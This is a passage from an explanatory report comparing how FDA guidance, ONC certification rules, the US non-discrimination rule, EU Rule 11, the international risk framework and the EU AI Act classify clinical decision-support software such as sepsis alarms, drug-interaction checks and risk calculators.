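The first criterion can depend on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings are also a pattern, but vital signs taken at separate visits generally are not. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns.

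The fourth criterion comes closest to Rudin's demand for readable models, but it is weaker. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. A developer can name machine learning as the method. In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the "logic or methods", but it now accepts a summary of the "general approach", which need not include the logic. A neural network could therefore qualify in principle. A doctor who knows how well it performed on similar patients can judge how far to trust it in general, but may not be able to tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

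Two of the FDA's examples show that software of any type can fail this criterion. A model trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that influenced each recommendation. Software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for depression also fails, because doctors cannot see the full study reports or tell which studies best match their patient.

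### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA changed its guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) considers them more than minor and finds it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
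|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Counts as a specific output, so it fails criterion 3 | The FDA dropped this statement and does not intend to enforce device rules for some long-term scores |
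| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A reason to restrict both single outputs and urgent uses, under criteria 3 and 4 | A consideration under criterion 4, linked to urgency but no longer to single outputs |

The FDA moved its concern about urgent decisions and automation bias (overreliance) from criterion 3 to criterion 4. It still considers clinicians unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. A company cannot avoid this by using the new exception for single recommendations, which covers only software that meets the other criteria. Some confusion may come from the 6 January version, which contained a leftover reference to urgent decisions that the FDA deleted on 29 January. In its examples, the FDA still often writes that urgent software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" without separating the reasons.

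In 2022 the FDA argued that people accept a single answer more readily than one item on a list. The sepsis treatment experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues gives some support for dropping that argument, because doctors who saw several options did not choose better than those who saw one.

The exception for single recommendations is hard to apply, however. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor loses little by seeing only one antibiotic if no other is suitable. But the software would also present one as the only suitable choice if it had wrongly ruled out the others, and a reviewer would want to find that error.

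Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The statute's four criteria do not mention urgency. The FDA in effect replies that nobody can review a recommendation without time to do so. This argument is persuasive for an alarm about a heart attack in progress, but less so for a model that warns of sepsis 12 hours ahead.

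### Three products under the US test

A drug-interaction rule can easily meet the criteria. It uses the patient's medication list, and the FDA lists drug-interaction notifications as an example of exempt software, provided that clinicians can review the basis for them. The developer of the warfarin rule described earlier could meet this condition by showing the doctor the evidence and the facts about the patient that triggered the warning.

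The way a hospital enforces a rule may affect whether the software is exempt, because exempt software must not be intended to replace or direct a clinician's judgement. The University of Pennsylvania's near-total block on prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic arguably replaced or directed that judgement, while a dismissible warning about the same pair would not.

A learned model that checks prescriptions may have more difficulty qualifying for the exemption. The FDA's example of an exempt interaction alert relies on approved drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. Software like MedAware's can flag a drug because it is unusual for similar patients, so there may be no published warning for the doctor to read. Its developer would have to explain the basis for the alert another way, such as by describing the data and the validation studies.

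The FDA explicitly says that software is a device if it analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. Its sepsis example applies regardless of how the software detects the condition, so it covers qSOFA (the three-item rule in the SCREEN trial) as well as Epic's boosted trees. A NEWS2 alert that calls an emergency team would probably be a device for the same reason.

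Long-term risk calculators have gained the most from the new guidance. In 2022 the FDA counted any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which made the software a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against, for example, software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still oversee the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or also used genetic data with no established relevance. These calculators are less secure than drug-interaction rules because the FDA could decide to enforce device rules against them without a new law.

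The exemption also covers many of the rules that failed in Boston. The FDA lists reminders for preventive care and for clinicians' orders as exempt, and these categories probably include the reminders about thyroid and lead tests. The fourth criterion does not protect against such failures, because a doctor cannot review the basis of an alert that never appears.

### "Predictive" and "evidence-based" decision support

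A second US agency classifies decision support by type. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. Its HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023, separated predictive decision support from evidence-based decision support.

Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out both definitions. Evidence-based support acts on listed kinds of data, such as diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and vital signs. Predictive support uses models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) notes that the predictive definition does not depend on risk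 or intended use. A model that predicts missed appointments could meet the same definition as one that predicts sepsis.

Epic's first sepsis model, a logistic regression, is predictive under this definition. NEWS is harder to classify, because people chose its point values but started from a score that others had tuned to patient data. The decision-tree score by Badriyah and colleagues, which is nearly identical to NEWS, is clearly predictive.

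Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Such a label would have helped hospitals that installed Epic's first sepsis model, especially if it had explained that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes.

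ONC is now removing both requirements. In December 2025 it proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have eliminated 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule eliminates only 14, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026), but it still removes the label. Most of its provisions take effect 60 days after publication (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December 2026 as the date of the label's removal, so in early December the requirements remain in force for only a few more weeks.

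ONC proposed removing the labels on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the non-discrimination rule should address the safety of algorithms. The first reason is probably accurate, but informing clinicians during care was only part of the labels' purpose. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and supervise software. Those teams can still demand the information in a contract, but a small hospital may have little power to insist.

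The label applied only to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, so it did not necessarily cover models that hospitals built for themselves. Hospitals also cannot tell from a label how a tool will perform locally or whether staff will respond to its alerts.

### The non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The definition includes neural networks, flowcharts and equations worked out by hand.

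Since May 2025, hospitals have had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. A hospital that still used the old kidney equation, with its multiplier for Black patients, would have to address it even though the equation is short and public and does not use machine learning.

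This rule covers more tools than any of the other US rules but addresses fewer kinds of harm than most of them. A sepsis alert can miss two thirds of cases without violating it, as long as it misses the same share in every group. The main responsibility also lies with the hospital, which may know little about software it bought. HTI-5 will make compliance harder, because the hospital will still have to find out whether a predictive tool uses race or sex, but federal certification will no longer require the vendor to describe the data used to train the tool.

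### Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation

European device law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on French prescribing software that checked patients' data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. It held that such a function is a medical device, even though it does not act on the human body. Software that is exempt in the United States can therefore need certification in Europe.

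The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, places devices in four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of class I software can usually declare themselves that it complies. For the higher classes, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must first assess the software.

Rule 11 classifies software by the decisions it informs. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

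If read literally, Rule 11 could put a great deal of software in class III, because many ordinary medical decisions could contribute to a death, as could a drug-interaction check that omits warfarin. European authorities have therefore interpreted the rule using an international framework that grades software more finely.

### The international risk framework

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators that includes the FDA and the European Commission, published a framework that grades software from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest) based on two factors. The first is whether the patient's condition is critical, serious or non-serious. The second is the significance of the software's output, which may be used to treat or diagnose, to drive the next steps in care, or only to inform them.

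The table shows the international category, followed by the class that EU guidance suggests under Rule 11.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (class III) | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) |
| Serious | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |

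The two systems differ most for low-risk software. The framework puts three of the nine combinations in its lowest category, but Rule 11 puts all three in class IIa, so a notified body has to assess them. This is the main complaint against Rule 11. A calculator that helps a doctor discuss a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease needs an outside assessment in Europe, while the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a very similar tool.

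The framework has the advantage of classifying products by the consequences of a wrong output, which stay the same when a developer replaces a point score with a neural network. But the category also depends heavily on how the manufacturer describes the product. A sepsis alarm, which concerns a critical condition, belongs in category IV if its maker says that it detects sepsis so that staff can treat it at once. It belongs in category III if the maker says that it picks out patients who need further tests, even though the nurse may see the same alert and respond in the same way.

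The framework's categories also depend on how bad an error could be, not how likely it is, so both versions of Epic's sepsis model would fall in the same category despite the large difference in their accuracy. Regulators are supposed to address accuracy at the next step, by requiring more evidence for more serious categories.

The framework is not binding, and the FDA uses it inconsistently. The 2026 guidance refers developers to it for further information about risk. Yet Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew a guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The guidance reissued three weeks later still lists that document among existing policies.

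In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Medical Device Regulation that would allow more low-risk software into class I. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must approve the change. Until they do, the original Rule 11 applies.

### The AI Act's definition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a distinction based on the type of algorithm. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system need not adapt after installation, so a model with fixed weights can qualify. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

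A drug-interaction rule that checks two names against a list fits that exclusion well, as does a qSOFA alarm. But under the same passage, systems built on human knowledge count as AI if they reason from that knowledge to reach a conclusion. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of an early expert system that diagnoses patients using knowledge encoded from doctors. The definition of AI therefore does not exactly follow the division between written and learned logic, and a large enough set of written rules could qualify as AI.

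Logistic regression is also hard to classify. The Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a regression that predicts deterioration, such as Kaiser Permanente's. If it does, half of the 12 deployed "AI" systems that van der Vegt and colleagues examined might not be AI under European law.

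Under the AI Act, a medical device that is an AI system is high-risk if it also needs assessment by a notified body, which Rule 11 requires for software in class IIa or above. Europe therefore first grades software under Rule 11 by the decisions it informs, then adds duties under the AI Act if the software is AI.

Those duties cover the quality of training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. So although the Act selects software by type, some of its requirements concern how the software is used.

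The Act's definition has applied since February 2025, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to August 2028. The Commission has also proposed changing device law so that the high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could instead introduce AI requirements through device law.

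### The same products under each rule

| | Drug-interaction rule | qSOFA sepsis alarm | Boosted-tree sepsis alarm | Ten-year risk calculator fitted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Exempt if clinicians can review its basis | Device | Device | FDA probably does not enforce device rules |
| ONC's definition (label ends 28 December 2026) | Not predictive | Not predictive | Predictive | Predictive |
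| US non-discrimination rule | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU Rule 11 | Class IIa or higher | Probably class IIb or III | Probably class IIb or III | Probably class IIa |
| EU AI Act | Probably not AI | Probably not AI | High-risk AI, with duties from August 2028 | Unclear |

Device law treats the two sepsis alarms alike because a false or missing alarm has the same consequences for the patient whichever algorithm is used. This is the best argument for sorting by function. Sorting this way also means lawmakers need not rewrite the rules whenever developers adopt a new technique. The weakness is that a regulator who concentrates on emergencies may overlook harm that builds up slowly. A kidney equation that delays transplants, for example, involves no urgent decision.

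ONC and the AI Act treat the alarms differently. The best reason for this is that a hospital can read the three conditions in qSOFA and look up the studies behind them, but needs the developer's help to learn what a boosted-tree model was trained on and where it fails. On this reasoning, the extra duties for the learned model make up for missing information and do not imply that it is more dangerous. But duties assigned by algorithm type do not cover written rules that are crude or broken.

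The FDA may combine the two approaches for generative AI, which includes language models such as the one behind AI Consult. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) said that devices that use generative AI may bring "unique risks" compared with traditional software and other AI, but it would still grade them by function. Covington (2026) describes the paper's two scales as the activity the software performs, from giving information to acting on its own, and the consequences of relying on a wrong output. These resemble the two scales of the 2014 framework but leave more room for software that acts without a clinician.

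The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but insists that they should not apply to software that is not legally a device. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

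Several of these systems have a gap around models that hospitals build for themselves. European law exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house from many requirements, under conditions such as there being no suitable equivalent on the market. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulating them like commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. A hospital that builds its own model can adjust the algorithm and the workflow together, but it has no outside reviewer to notice if both are wrong.
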